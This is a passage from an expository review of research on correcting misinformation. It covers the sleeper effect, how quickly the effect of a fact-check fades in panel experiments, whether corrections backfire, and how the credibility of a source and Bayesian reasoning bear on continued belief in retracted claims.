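Students had to read each paragraph of the article twice and underline its main point, so they learned its arguments much more thoroughly than the correction in the note. The researchers had also added phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe" to make readers resist the article. Some of that resistance may have been irritation, which could have worn off even if students remembered the note. The result also comes from a single topic, and the team that devised the procedure had failed to get the effect with an article about traffic rules.

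Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that persuasion increased over time when both the arguments and the discrediting information had a strong initial impact. The increase was larger when the discrediting information came after the arguments, as corrections usually do. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the sleeper effect to warning labels on fake news. Someone who sees a headline with a warning may later get the same headline from a friend without one, and by then may no longer connect the headline with the warning.

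Pratkanis and colleagues explain the effect by supposing that the message and the correction push opinion in opposite directions, and that the correction fades faster. Suppose the article raises agreement by 6 points and the note correcting it lowers agreement by 6, so opinion doesn't change at first. If six weeks later the article still adds 3 points and the note subtracts only 1, agreement will have risen by 2 points, even though both effects have weakened.

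A weaker note might initially remove only 3 of the 6 points. If it fades at the same rate as before, it will remove only half a point after six weeks, while the article still contributes 3. Agreement then falls from 3 points to 2.5, even though the correction has lost most of its force. A sleeper effect therefore requires a correction that is strong at first and then fades quickly, while the message stays influential, which helps explain why the effect is so hard to find.

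It may also explain why belief regression is much easier to find. In the sleeper experiments, people met an argument for the first time, and its influence faded along with the correction's. Many of the myths in the regression studies were already familiar, and people may have believed them for years. A belief like that is unlikely to weaken much in a month, so when the correction fades, the belief returns.

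## How fast the effect of a correction fades

Political scientists use panel experiments to study how the effect of a correction fades. They randomly assign some people to read a fact-check, then interview everyone again days or weeks later. These experiments often have thousands of participants and use claims in the news at the time, so people may come across the claim again between interviews. The usual measure is the share of the effect that remains. If belief in the claim is 10 points lower in the fact-check group than in the control group at first, and 4 points lower later, 40% of the effect remains.

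### Mostly gone in two weeks

Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) ran two preregistered panel experiments with 6,983 people, reported in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, US adults in the first experiment saw real claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley, some true and some false, that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had checked. They rated their belief in each claim straight away and again two weeks later. The fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect had gone by the second rating.

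The second experiment used two misleading claims, one about Donald Trump's supposed plans to cut Medicare and the other about Kamala Harris's supposed support for defunding the police. This time the researchers assigned participants different delays before the follow-up survey. In an ordinary panel, people who answer promptly may differ from those who answer late, so a difference between day 3 and day 12 could reflect differences between those people rather than the passage of time. The effect of the fact-checks weakened after about five to seven days.

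Some participants, chosen at random, also received "accuracy reminders", which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate but did not repeat the full fact-check. These participants were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks. That is encouraging for such a cheap measure, but the evidence covers only two claims. The effect may also depend on who gets the reminder. Coppock and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy nudges, a similar technique, work mainly on Democrats and independents and do little for conservatives.

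Chae and colleagues found no durable belief echoes when they studied Trump and Harris, about whom most Americans already had a firm opinion. Thorson did find echoes, but with a fictional candidate.

The corrected results of the 2020 election experiments by Coppock and colleagues also show little sign of an echo. The original article put the effects on attitudes below a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, but *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* traces those figures to an error in the computer code. In the recalculated results, the false claims lowered attitude scores by 0.74 points and the fact-checks raised them by 0.80, so on average the corrections undid the small damage the claims had done.

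### Known but no longer in mind

*Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction*, a summary from Song's research group, suggests that the effect fades so fast because the correction stops being "top of mind", though people don't necessarily forget it. Ruth would still know about the burst pipe but not think of it when choosing where to eat.

The best argument for this view is that the reminders worked without repeating the correction, so they couldn't have restored it for people who had forgotten it. But the reminders came between the fact-check and the final test, when many people presumably still remembered the correction. Thinking about a correction again makes it easier to remember later, so the reminders may have worked by preventing forgetting. People might also guess that a claim is false if researchers keep asking them whether it is accurate.

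A single reminder just before the final rating would be a better test. Belief should drop at once to about where it was after the fact-check if people still know the correction, but the reminder should have little effect if they have forgotten it. The experiment would also need a group that got the reminder without ever reading the fact-check, to show how much of any drop came from suspicion alone.

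The one-month memory study was close to this test. Asking people about the corrections just before they rated their beliefs should have brought any remembered correction to mind, but it made no difference to the ratings. For most of the false statements they believed after a month, people misremembered the correction or were unsure about it. Forgetting a correction therefore seems to be a bigger problem after a month than failing to bring a remembered one to mind.

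Memory also seems to matter for inoculation, which means warning people about misinformation before they see it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports that boosters aimed at memory made the protection from inoculation last longer.

The "top of mind" account may better describe what people do outside surveys. Being asked in a survey whether a specific claim is true is a strong cue to remember the fact-check. Someone scrolling past a post gets no such cue and could be influenced by a claim they would reject in an interview.

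### How fast persuasion fades in general

Effects found in other kinds of survey experiments also fade. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) ran 18 panel experiments on topics such as free trade, immigration and the minimum wage, most of which repeated other researchers' work. On average, 44% of the original effect remained after about ten days.

The share of the effect that lasted varied widely around the average. Research evidence about whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93% of its effect, while telling people what most economists think about a policy kept 15%. Wording a question about gun control in terms of safety or of rights had a strong effect at first and none ten days later. The size of the initial effect did not predict how long it would last.

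In Coppock's explanation, an opinion combines several considerations, each with its own weight. A message can add a new consideration or temporarily give more weight to one people already have. The effects of new information should last longer, and on average they did. Effects that Coppock expected to last well kept 58% of their original size, compared with 34% for those in the middle and 18% for those expected to fade.

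This support is weaker than it seems, because Coppock preregistered predictions for ten of the experiments, but none of those ten was in the group whose effects were expected to last well. For one experiment in that group, on the Patriot Act, earlier research had shown that the effect lasted ten days.

If the theory is right, different parts of a fact-check may fade at different speeds. A PolitiFact article contains both evidence and a graphic with a verdict such as "Pants on Fire". Readers might lose the verdict as quickly as they lost the economists' opinion and keep more of the evidence. None of the panel experiments on fact-checks described here separates the two.

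In one of the 18 experiments, people read newspaper opinion pieces and answered questions again 10 and 30 days later. The pieces kept 52% of their initial effect after 10 days and 50% after 30. If the effect had kept shrinking at its initial rate, only 14% would have been left after 30 days. Coppock suggests that people give a new argument too much weight just after reading it and later settle on a more ordinary weight. Part of a correction's early decline could come from the same adjustment rather than from people forgetting the correction or failing to think of it.

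### Other panels

In their 2020 election panels, Coppock and colleagues used claims that had first appeared online an average of thirteen days earlier. Participants rated each claim from 0 (completely certain it is false) to 100 (completely certain it is true). Reading a claim raised belief by 4.3 points, and also reading the fact-check lowered it by 10.5. People who read both ended about 6 points below people who read neither, many of whom had probably seen the claim already.

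The article reported that 66% of a correction's effect remained after a week and 50% after more than two weeks. The errata change these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%, and withdraw the claim that the effect was still detectable after two weeks. The 34.3% is an average across the only six claims that researchers followed for that long. The correction of a claim that Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children kept nearly all its effect, and the other five corrections had no detectable effect left. These later comparisons use the group that read neither a claim nor a fact-check, because for ethical reasons the researchers showed the fact-checks at the end of the first interview to everyone who had read a claim without one.

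Porter and Wood (2021) ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and report in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* that most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. According to Coppock and colleagues, the follow-up covered three of the countries, where 11 of 17 corrections still had a detectable effect and 40% of the initial effect remained. They give a similar figure, 39% after two weeks, for the June and July 2021 experiments in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*.

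They also mention an exception, a set of COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States and Great Britain whose effects did not persist. The fact-checks dealt with four claims, including that hydroxychloroquine cures the disease and that China made the virus as a weapon, and at first lowered belief in them by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. By the next interview, about five weeks later in the US and eight in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect a significant effect.

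In *Correcting campaign misinformation*, Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024) tested a fact-check of a claim from the 2017 British election that EU migrants had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. According to the fact-check, migration did cost the service money, but new treatments and better care cost ten times as much. The fact-check moved belief in the claim by 0.19 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale, depending on whether participants thought it came from an independent organisation, the *Guardian* or the *Daily Telegraph*. An average of 16 days later, the effects were between −0.02 and 0.06 points.

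Carnahan, Bergan and Lee (2021), in *Do Corrective Effects Last?*, found that corrections about immigration in the United States still had a detectable effect up to four weeks later.

| Subject | Time to later interview | Effect at first | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politicians | 2 weeks | More accurate beliefs | Little |
| 2020 US election | 1 week | About 6 points out of 100 | 49% |
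| 2020 US election, six claims | Over 2 weeks | Clear for five of the six | 34%, not significant |
| Various claims, three countries | 2 weeks | More accurate beliefs | 40% |
| COVID-19 vaccines, ten countries | 2 weeks | More accurate beliefs | 39% |
| COVID-19, United States | About 5 weeks | 0.23 on a 4-point scale | None detected |
| COVID-19, Great Britain | About 8 weeks | 0.25 on a 4-point scale | None detected |
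| Migration and the British health service | 16 days | 0.19 to 0.30 on a 5-point scale | None detected |
| Immigration, United States | Up to 4 weeks | More accurate beliefs | Still detectable |
| Persuasion in general, 18 experiments | 10 days | Varied widely | 44% |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | 30 days | Large for all five subjects | 50% |

The effect of a correction seems to fade about as fast as the effects of other persuasion for the first week or two. It is less clear whether it then levels off, as the effect of the opinion pieces did, or continues towards zero, as the COVID-19 results suggest.

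### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring the effect at different times. A correction's effect can be at 40% of its initial size after two weeks and undetectable after eight, so both results can be correct.

Whether a study can detect a remaining effect also depends on how many people take part. In the British election experiment, the estimate for the *Telegraph* version at follow-up was 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.14. The true effect could have been as large as 0.20, two thirds of the initial effect, so the experiment can't show that the effect had vanished. The COVID-19 panels were larger, and their results rule out that more than about a quarter of the effect remained in the US, or more than about a third in Britain.

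People may also meet the claim again, or hear new arguments for it. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) tested this in a four-wave experiment on climate change, *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, with 2,898 participants in the final wave. As MPR News reported in *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022), participants first read an accurate science article, which improved their grasp of the facts and made them more likely to want government action. In the second and third waves, the researchers randomly assigned people to read more science, an article about the partisan debate, or an opinion piece sceptical of climate science.

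The gains from the first article faded with time, and GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* reports that reading sceptical articles nearly eliminated them. Because the researchers assigned the articles at random, this is good evidence that opposing material can undo a correction, rather than just that people who seek out such material were harder to convince. In the British experiment, campaigning also continued for days after most people had read the fact-check, but nobody assigned people's exposure to it, so its contribution to the fading is unknown.

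A correction can also appear to fade because belief falls in the control group, for instance if news coverage debunks the claim in the meantime. This did not happen in the British experiment. For someone who began in the middle of the scale, Horvath and colleagues' results predict a control-group score of 2.81 at the end of the first interview and 2.80 at the second. The effect faded because the people who had read the fact-check moved back toward their earlier beliefs.

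Drop-out can distort the results in the other direction. Suppose a fact-check lowers belief by 2 points among the more attentive half of participants and by 1 point among the rest, an average of 1.5, and only the attentive half return for the second interview. If the effect among them is now 1 point, dividing 1 by 1.5 suggests that two thirds of the effect remains, when only half of it does for these people. Coppock avoids this by calculating both effects only for people who answered both times, but the result can't show how fast the effect faded among those who dropped out.

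The British researchers lost 682 of their 2,523 participants between interviews. Age and social class predicted who dropped out, but reading the fact-check did not, so drop-out probably doesn't explain why the effect disappeared.

Political division is a less convincing explanation for why corrections fade than it first appears. The effects of the COVID-19 fact-checks faded in Britain as well as in the more divided United States. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports lasting gains on a divisive subject. After the 2020 election, 64% of Republicans said they lacked confidence in its fairness, compared with 11% of Democrats.

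Some experiments corrected people more than once, with mixed results. Carnahan and colleagues found that repeated exposure made the effect last longer. In the COVID-19 panels, some participants read the same fact-checks in two successive waves. The second reading lowered belief again, by the same amount as it did for people reading them for the first time, so repetition restored the effect but did not strengthen it.

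Much more exposure to fact-checks may have a larger effect. In the South African experiment in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, researchers encouraged people to follow fact-checks every two weeks for six months, through WhatsApp messages or podcasts. Participants learned much of the content and became better at recognising new false claims, especially if they were paid to keep up. Few people would follow fact-checks this regularly without payment.

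## Whether corrections can strengthen the false belief

A correction whose effect disappears within two months at least does no harm. But for years, researchers and journalists worried about a backfire effect, in which the correction strengthens the false belief. If this were common, Colin would often do better to keep quiet.

It could happen through familiarity, if Ruth forgets Colin's denial but his mention of inspectors still rings a bell.

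A correction could also strengthen the false belief by leading someone to argue against the correction. Suppose Ruth is campaigning for stricter food inspections. Colin's news is unwelcome, so she looks for reasons to reject it and remembers a smell from the kitchen and a bad meal in March. She may end the conversation with more reasons to believe the story than she had at the start.

### Why repeating a claim seemed dangerous

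The worry about familiarity comes from the illusory truth effect. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared every time and the rest were new. On a seven-point scale, average confidence in the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while confidence in the new ones stayed level.

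The effect appeared in later experiments even when researchers warned people that repeated statements were no more likely to be true. Some people who knew that the Scottish pleated skirt is called a kilt still became more likely to believe it is called a sari after reading that more than once. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

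A denial that repeats the claim could therefore strengthen belief in it. But repetition added only half a point in the 1977 experiment, so a correction would have to lose nearly all its effect before familiarity could outweigh it.

The best-known evidence that corrections can strengthen a false belief comes from an experiment with a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes the experiment, which Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz wrote up in 2007 but never published. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered many of the myths as facts. They also had a more negative attitude to the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer.

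Only the second result is evidence of backfire. Readers who took a myth for a fact may have believed it before they saw the flyer and then forgotten the correction. In 2013, Cameron and colleagues tested the same flyer against other formats, measuring people's knowledge beforehand and again a week later. Every format reduced misconceptions. The myths-and-facts format worked best, and the facts-only format worked worst.

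A 2017 experiment by Pluviano and colleagues seemed to provide new evidence that corrections can backfire. A week after reading ten vaccine myths next to the corresponding facts, participants believed more strongly in side effects and a link with autism than people who had read unrelated health advice. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 people in the UK, about three times as many as in the original. They also added a group that saw only the myths, each labelled as a myth, without the facts.

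No group ended up with stronger misconceptions than the control group, either immediately or a week later. The myths and facts together initially reduced worry about side effects and belief in the autism link, but after a week the difference from the control group was no longer clearly significant. The myths alone had no detectable effect.

### Corrections that people have political reasons to reject

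The evidence for backfire through argument comes mainly from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In 2005, they had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a speech by President George W. Bush defending the Iraq war. For some students, the article went on to describe the Duelfer Report, which found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion. All the students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles, but that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed the weapons right before US forces arrived.

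Among conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% agreed with it. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler argue that distrust of the media can't easily explain the increase among conservatives, because people who distrust a correction should ignore it and keep the same belief. They think conservatives argued against the correction in their heads and convinced themselves further.

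But only 33 of the students were conservatives. The percentages imply that either nine of 14 or seven of 11 agreed after reading the correction, so the apparent backfire depends on three or four students. Believers could also accept that nobody had found any weapons and still agree with the statement, since nobody would find weapons that Saddam had hidden or destroyed.

The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler tested the same issue again with a different article and a simpler question. This time, the correction made conservatives less likely, rather than more likely, to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the Bush administration had by then moved away from this justification for the war, that conservatives cared less about the issue, or that the new wording changed the result. They report several backfires across their four experiments, but they tested only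 this issue twice.

*Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review chapter, cites some separate evidence about counter-argument from a study of survey responses after the US government announced a sharp fall in unemployment in October 2012. Republicans who took longer to estimate the unemployment rate gave less accurate answers. They may have been arguing against the figure, but people also take longer when they are unsure.

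Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire on a much larger scale, in five experiments covering 52 issues and more than 10,100 people. They included the issue of Iraq's weapons and chose misleading claims by politicians on both sides. For example, they paired Paul Ryan's claim that Barack Obama stood for an unqualified right to abortion with the fact that abortions had declined during Obama's first term.

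None of the 52 corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections made beliefs significantly more accurate on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. If the corrections had done nothing, chance alone would probably have produced one or two significant backfires in that many tests.

In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, the researchers said that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other political side. Partisanship therefore seems to change how far people move after a correction, but not usually in which direction.

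Corrections could still backfire among a small group of very committed people. The 2023 vaccine study separately analysed the third of participants with the strongest combination of doubts about vaccines and personal investment in the subject. Corrections did not backfire among them either, and the myths and facts together reduced their worry about side effects at first. But each group included only about 25 of these participants, too few to rule out a small backfire.

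### When the correction is the first mention

Many people have already heard the common myths about vaccines, so repeating one in a correction adds little familiarity. The risk that a correction strengthens a false belief should be greatest when it introduces people to the claim. Testing this requires comparing people who read only the correction with people who read neither the claim nor the correction. The online warehouse experiments lacked this comparison.

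Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick ran three experiments with 1,718 people. They used six false and six true claims that few people knew, such as the true one that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Each fact-check repeated the claim and added only "TRUE" or "FALSE", so readers had no explanation to help them remember the verdict. A week later, participants used scales from 0 to 10 to rate statements that someone who believed the claim would tend to agree with, and then to rate the claims themselves.

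In the third experiment, some participants had to memorise a complicated pattern of dots while reading each fact-check. The extra task should have made the verdict harder to remember while leaving the claim familiar. The table shows the average scores for false claims after a week.

| Experiment | Reasoning: never met the claim | Reasoning: read only the correction | Belief: never met the claim | Belief: read only the correction |
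|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.06 | 5.40 | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| Second | 5.01 | 4.99 | 4.29 | 3.99 |
| Third | 5.11 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 4.02 |
| Third, with complicated dots | 5.11 | 5.08 | 4.52 | 4.16 |

The first experiment found a small backfire in people's reasoning (p = .022) but none in their direct ratings of belief. The second, larger experiment found no backfire on either measure. In the third, the correction significantly reduced both scores unless people had been memorising the complicated dot patterns. Across the three experiments, the reasoning scores were about nine times more likely if corrections had no effect than if they had an effect.

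The researchers separately recruited the people who never encountered the claims, instead of assigning them at random. Small differences between the groups, including the apparent backfire in the first experiment and the apparent benefit in the third, could therefore reflect who took part.

The second experiment also tested some people immediately, and those who had read only the correction scored just 3.65 on reasoning. A week later that benefit had vanished. Reading a claim had evidently left some trace, because people who had read the false claims without a verdict still scored 5.51, about half a point above those who had never seen them. Those who had also read "FALSE" probably remembered enough of the verdict to cancel out that trace, rather than forgetting everything they had read.

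Autry and Duarte (2021) reported a backfire effect in which people relied more on a detail after reading a denial of it, such as "the car was not blue", when nobody had suggested that it was. The effect was not significant in their second experiment. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) followed up the first experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*. They point out that such a denial is an odd thing to write, and readers may assume there is a reason for mentioning the detail.

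The researchers therefore wrote news reports in which a denial would seem natural. In one, a football club's chairman explains that a star player's absence from the next match is not due to a failed drug test. Among 276 people who wrote their own answers to questions about the reports, reading only the denial did not significantly increase reliance on the claim. In a second experiment, 604 people answered on rating scales. The denial reduced reliance on the claim when people were tested immediately and made no difference after a week.

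The third experiment, with another 276 people, included two corrections that readers had reason to distrust. In one, a city spokesperson says the cost of a new stadium did not cause a budget deficit. Here the written answers did show a backfire, but the rating scales did not. One participant reasoned that since the city denied it, the deficit was "probably due to the sports arena".

The written answers are weaker evidence than they look. People who have read nothing about a stadium rarely mention one, so their score is close to zero and a denial that mentions a stadium can only raise it. Still, the participant's reasoning has nothing to do with familiarity, and it shows, contrary to Nyhan and Reifler's argument, that distrust can do more than make people ignore a correction.

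### When individual people end up more convinced

These tests all compare averages, but some individuals rate a false claim higher after a correction than before it. This doesn't necessarily mean the correction backfired, because people seldom give the same rating twice.

Suppose a correction lowers everyone's real belief by one point, but each person's ratings before and after it also differ by chance, typically by about two points. If the chance differences follow a bell curve, about 31% of people will rate the claim higher after the correction even though they believe it less.

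The share of people whose false belief grows stronger after a correction therefore means little without the same figure for people who read no correction. In the 2023 vaccine study, 5% of those who read the myths and facts had stronger misconceptions immediately afterwards than at the start, compared with 20% of the control group. A week later the figures were 12% and 10%, a difference of only a couple of people. For the same reason, the roughly 10% of people whose false belief was stronger at the end of the one-month memory study than at the start are not evidence of backfire.

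These figures also don't rule out that corrections strengthened the false belief in some people, since a large group that improves can hide a small one that gets worse. To find that small group, researchers would have to correct people on many claims and see whether the same people's false beliefs repeatedly grew stronger.

Noisy measurement may also explain some of the backfires in average belief that small studies report. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* repeats Swire-Thompson and colleagues' point that most studies finding backfire measured belief with a single question. Chance errors are as likely to lower a group's average as to raise it. But with few people and one question, some experiments will show a rise in belief by luck, and a surprising rise is more likely to attract attention than a small fall.

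### Why the advice about repeating myths changed

Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012), in an earlier review also called *Misinformation and Its Correction*, told communicators to avoid repeating a myth and to emphasise the facts. In 2020, Lewandowsky and Ecker wrote with Chadwick that recommendations to avoid repetition entirely "were unwarranted". The predicted harm had not appeared even in experiments designed to produce it. If a correction leaves out the myth, readers may not realise which of their beliefs the facts contradict, and there is evidence that seeing the claim next to its correction helps people revise their belief.

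It still makes sense to limit how often a correction repeats the false claim. One mention is enough to identify it, and further mentions make it more familiar without making the correction clearer. A denial can also spread a way of thinking about a subject, even among people who believe the denial. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick give the example of an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax". Listeners may believe the official and still come away thinking of climate policy as a threat to their finances.

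Denying a rumour that hardly anyone has heard may also achieve little. In most of the tests with unfamiliar claims, a bare denial made little or no difference after a week, and publicising the rumour may bring its source more attention. Colin has good reason to correct Ruth, who already believes the story, but much less reason to put up a sign in the window saying that inspectors never closed the restaurant.

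## Doubting the correction, and when keeping a belief is reasonable

Colin is a friend of the restaurant's owner, so Ruth might reasonably wonder if he is covering something up. If she decides he is, she can remember everything he told her and still believe that inspectors closed the place.

Participants in O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and then read a correction saying they were not. Swire-Thompson and colleagues report that over 40% of those who remembered the correction did not believe it. These people used the original claim in their reasoning about as much as people who had never read a correction.

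If this is typical, an average can make continued influence look stranger than it is. In the warehouse experiment by Bush and colleagues, for example, the plain retraction removed a little more than half of what the claim had added. Bush and colleagues didn't ask the students whether they believed the retraction, and the average would have been the same if 44% had rejected it outright and the other 56% had accepted it completely.

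But O'Rear and Radvansky asked about belief straight after the reasoning questions. Someone who has just relied on a retracted claim may want their answers to look consistent, and so say that they doubted the retraction.

One experiment avoids this problem by taking the two measures a week apart. In *Belief in Corrective Feedback for Common Misconceptions* (2017), Rich, Van Loon and colleagues had 62 students judge statements such as "bulls are enraged by the color red", and then told them which answers were wrong. Some students also read a short explanation. All of them rated their belief in the feedback from 0 to 100 and answered the same questions a week later.

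Students who got no explanation rated their belief in the feedback at only 49 on average, although it came from university researchers and concerned matters like the eyesight of bulls. A week later, they correctly answered 43% of the questions they had originally got wrong. Students who read an explanation rated their belief at 68 on average and later correctly answered 74%. The more a student believed a piece of feedback, the more likely they were to answer correctly later, even after accounting for explanations and the student's confidence in the original mistake.

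In a second experiment, 48 students rated their belief in the feedback before any explanation appeared. Belief again predicted who would answer correctly a week later among students who then got no explanation, but it had no detectable effect among those who got one. The explanations helped most with feedback that students had doubted, which suggests that much of their doubt came from having no reason to change their minds.

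This may be why outright disbelief was much rarer in the one-month memory study, where every correction came with an explanation. So the minibus figure can't serve as a general estimate of how many people reject corrections.

### Who issues the correction

People who distrust a correction may doubt that its source knows the truth or that its source is telling it. When Guillory and Geraci (2010) asked participants why a retraction had appeared, most thought someone was correcting a mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up. Those who suspected a cover-up relied more on the original claim.

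In 2013, the same researchers used a story about a politician taking a bribe and varied who denied it. Trustworthy sources made the denial more effective, while expert ones did not. But the "experts" included the accused politician and his campaign manager, who were close to the events and had strong reasons to lie.

Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, separated expertise from trustworthiness more carefully. Fifty-three students read six news stories, including one about a mining company that had supposedly poisoned a river. The retractions came from people whom others had rated on both qualities. The table shows how much the students relied on the original claim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

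| Source of the retraction | Reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.31 |
| Little expertise, little trust | 5.04 |
| Much expertise, little trust | 5.19 |
| Little expertise, much trust | 4.37 |
| Much expertise, much trust | 4.33 |
| The most of both | 4.55 |

Only retractions from trusted sources reduced reliance on the claim, and by less than a point. The source's expertise made no detectable difference. Students did not report believing the trusted sources' retractions any more than the others, so the belief ratings don't explain why trust mattered.

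Studies have not consistently found an advantage for trusted sources. It was not significant in Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, and *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that trustworthy sources did no better than expert ones. Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis found no significant effect of the corrector's credibility. Readers may give little attention to a name and job title in a short news story but would give more to a friend, so these experiments may underestimate how much it matters to Ruth that the correction came from Colin.

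Ecker and Antonio's second experiment also tested whether a claim can influence people who fully believe its retraction. This time, 68 students rated the credibility of each message as they read it. In the condition with a highly trusted source, 23 students gave the retraction the highest possible rating. They still scored 4.83 for reliance on the claim, compared with 3.13 when students had never read the claim and 4.93 when they had read it without a retraction.

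This result counts against the idea that retracted claims continue to influence people only because they disbelieve the retraction, but the experiment was unusual in that none of its retractions worked. Ecker and Antonio suspect that rating every message made students sceptical. Students had also rated the original claims as quite credible, and some may have rated both a claim and its retraction as fully credible without deciding between them.

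### How much belief should remain

If people have some reason to doubt a correction, they should keep some of the belief. Suppose Ruth at first thinks there is a 0.10 probability that inspectors closed the restaurant. A neighbour's story raises this to 0.50. Colin then says that the neighbour invented the story, and Ruth thinks there is a 0.6 probability that he is right.

If Colin is right, the story is worthless and her belief should go back to 0.10. If he is wrong, and his remark tells her nothing else, it should stay at 0.50. Weighting the two possibilities gives

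0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.26

A researcher would record a persistence effect of 0.16 even though Ruth has made no mistake. In this example, a retraction removes a share of the added belief equal to people's trust in the retraction, which is 60% for Ruth. Only complete trust would bring her back to 0.10.

A denial can lower Ruth's belief further. If Colin says that there were no inspectors, and he is right, the probability falls to 0 instead of 0.10. With the same trust in him as before, Ruth should end at 0.20. If her trust is 0.8, she should return to 0.10, and if it is higher, she should believe the story less than before she heard it.

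The calculation assumes that an unreliable correction gives Ruth no information, but sometimes it does. If she thinks Colin would deny the story only if there was something to hide, his denial should make her more suspicious. One participant in the experiments on unfamiliar claims reasoned this way about a city that denied overspending on a stadium.

Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, developed a fuller version of this account. They treat the claim and its retraction as statements by two witnesses who contradict each other, so a reasonable listener has to judge the witnesses as well as the claim. The account is Bayesian, meaning it uses the rules of probability to work out how much each new statement should change a belief.

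Suppose the neighbour is right 90% of the time, which is just enough to raise Ruth's belief from 0.10 to 0.50. If Colin is equally reliable and speaks independently, the two statements cancel and her belief should return to 0.10. If Colin is right only 75% of the time, it should fall to 0.25.

A correction usually comes from someone who knows about the original claim, so it may not be independent evidence. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019) gives the example of a correction from a second reporter at the same news network. If the first report influenced what the second reporter said, the correction is weaker evidence than one from someone with no connection to the story. Some belief in the claim can then be reasonable even if both reporters are equally reliable.

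### What distrust explains

Desai and colleagues tested their model with 101 people. On average, participants accepted the assumptions under which it is reasonable to keep some of the belief, and they thought less of sources who contradicted each other. The retracted information also continued to influence them, as it usually does. But very few participants could carry out the model's full calculation, so people may reach roughly the right answer without reasoning that way.

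The 2019 conference paper, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants still agreed with statements that depended on the claim after it was retracted. But when asked directly how likely the claim was, they gave a probability below the model's, and even below its estimated starting point. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should have kept some of their belief but did not.

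This is a problem for the idea that continued influence comes from reasonable doubt about the retraction. If participants had doubted the retraction, they should have rated the claim as fairly likely. Instead, they rated it as unlikely and kept using it, like the version of Ruth who would answer a direct question correctly but still blames "the hygiene trouble" for the empty tables.

*Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) tested the account by varying the credibility of the sources of the claim and the retraction. In two experiments with about 150 people each, the claim had a large continued influence (*d* above 0.82) when its source was the more credible one and none when its source was less credible, as we would expect from a reasonable listener.

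In the second experiment, however, the claim also continued to influence participants when the two sources were equally credible (*d* above 0.51). Hey and colleagues argue that reasonable doubt can't explain this and that memory errors must also play a part. Their argument works if participants treated the two sources as independent. If participants thought the second source was reacting to the first, some remaining belief could still be reasonable, though probably not as much as they showed.

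The same team's 2026 experiment, *The continued influence effect and situation models*, is harder to reconcile with the idea that people weigh sources carefully. In the story about the polluted waterworks, the claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a blogger with a record of misleading posts. Some of the 435 participants read about each source just before its statement. Others read the statement, answered questions about the story, and only then learned about the source.

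About 45 minutes later, the credibility of the sources affected people's judgements only if they had learned how credible the sources were before reading the statements. A reasonable person who learns that a story came from an unreliable blogger should trust the story less, whether they learn this before or after reading it.

Perhaps the people who learned about the sources late had forgotten the descriptions by the time of the test. They did rate the bloggers as less credible, but they could see the descriptions as they did so. People who learned about the sources early may have forgotten the descriptions too, but they had already formed a view of the story with the sources in mind, and they could keep that view without remembering the reason for it.

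Distrust is an even poorer explanation when participants accepted the debriefing. In the first firefighter experiment, 57% of the difference between the two groups remained after the debriefing. For distrust to explain this, by the calculation above, students would have had to give the debriefing only a 43% chance of being true. Yet none of them voiced suspicion in interviews, and the debriefing came from the people who had invented the evidence. Some students may have been too polite to admit that they no longer trusted the experimenters, but the interviewers would probably have noticed that much doubt.

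### Whether a belief should return to its starting point

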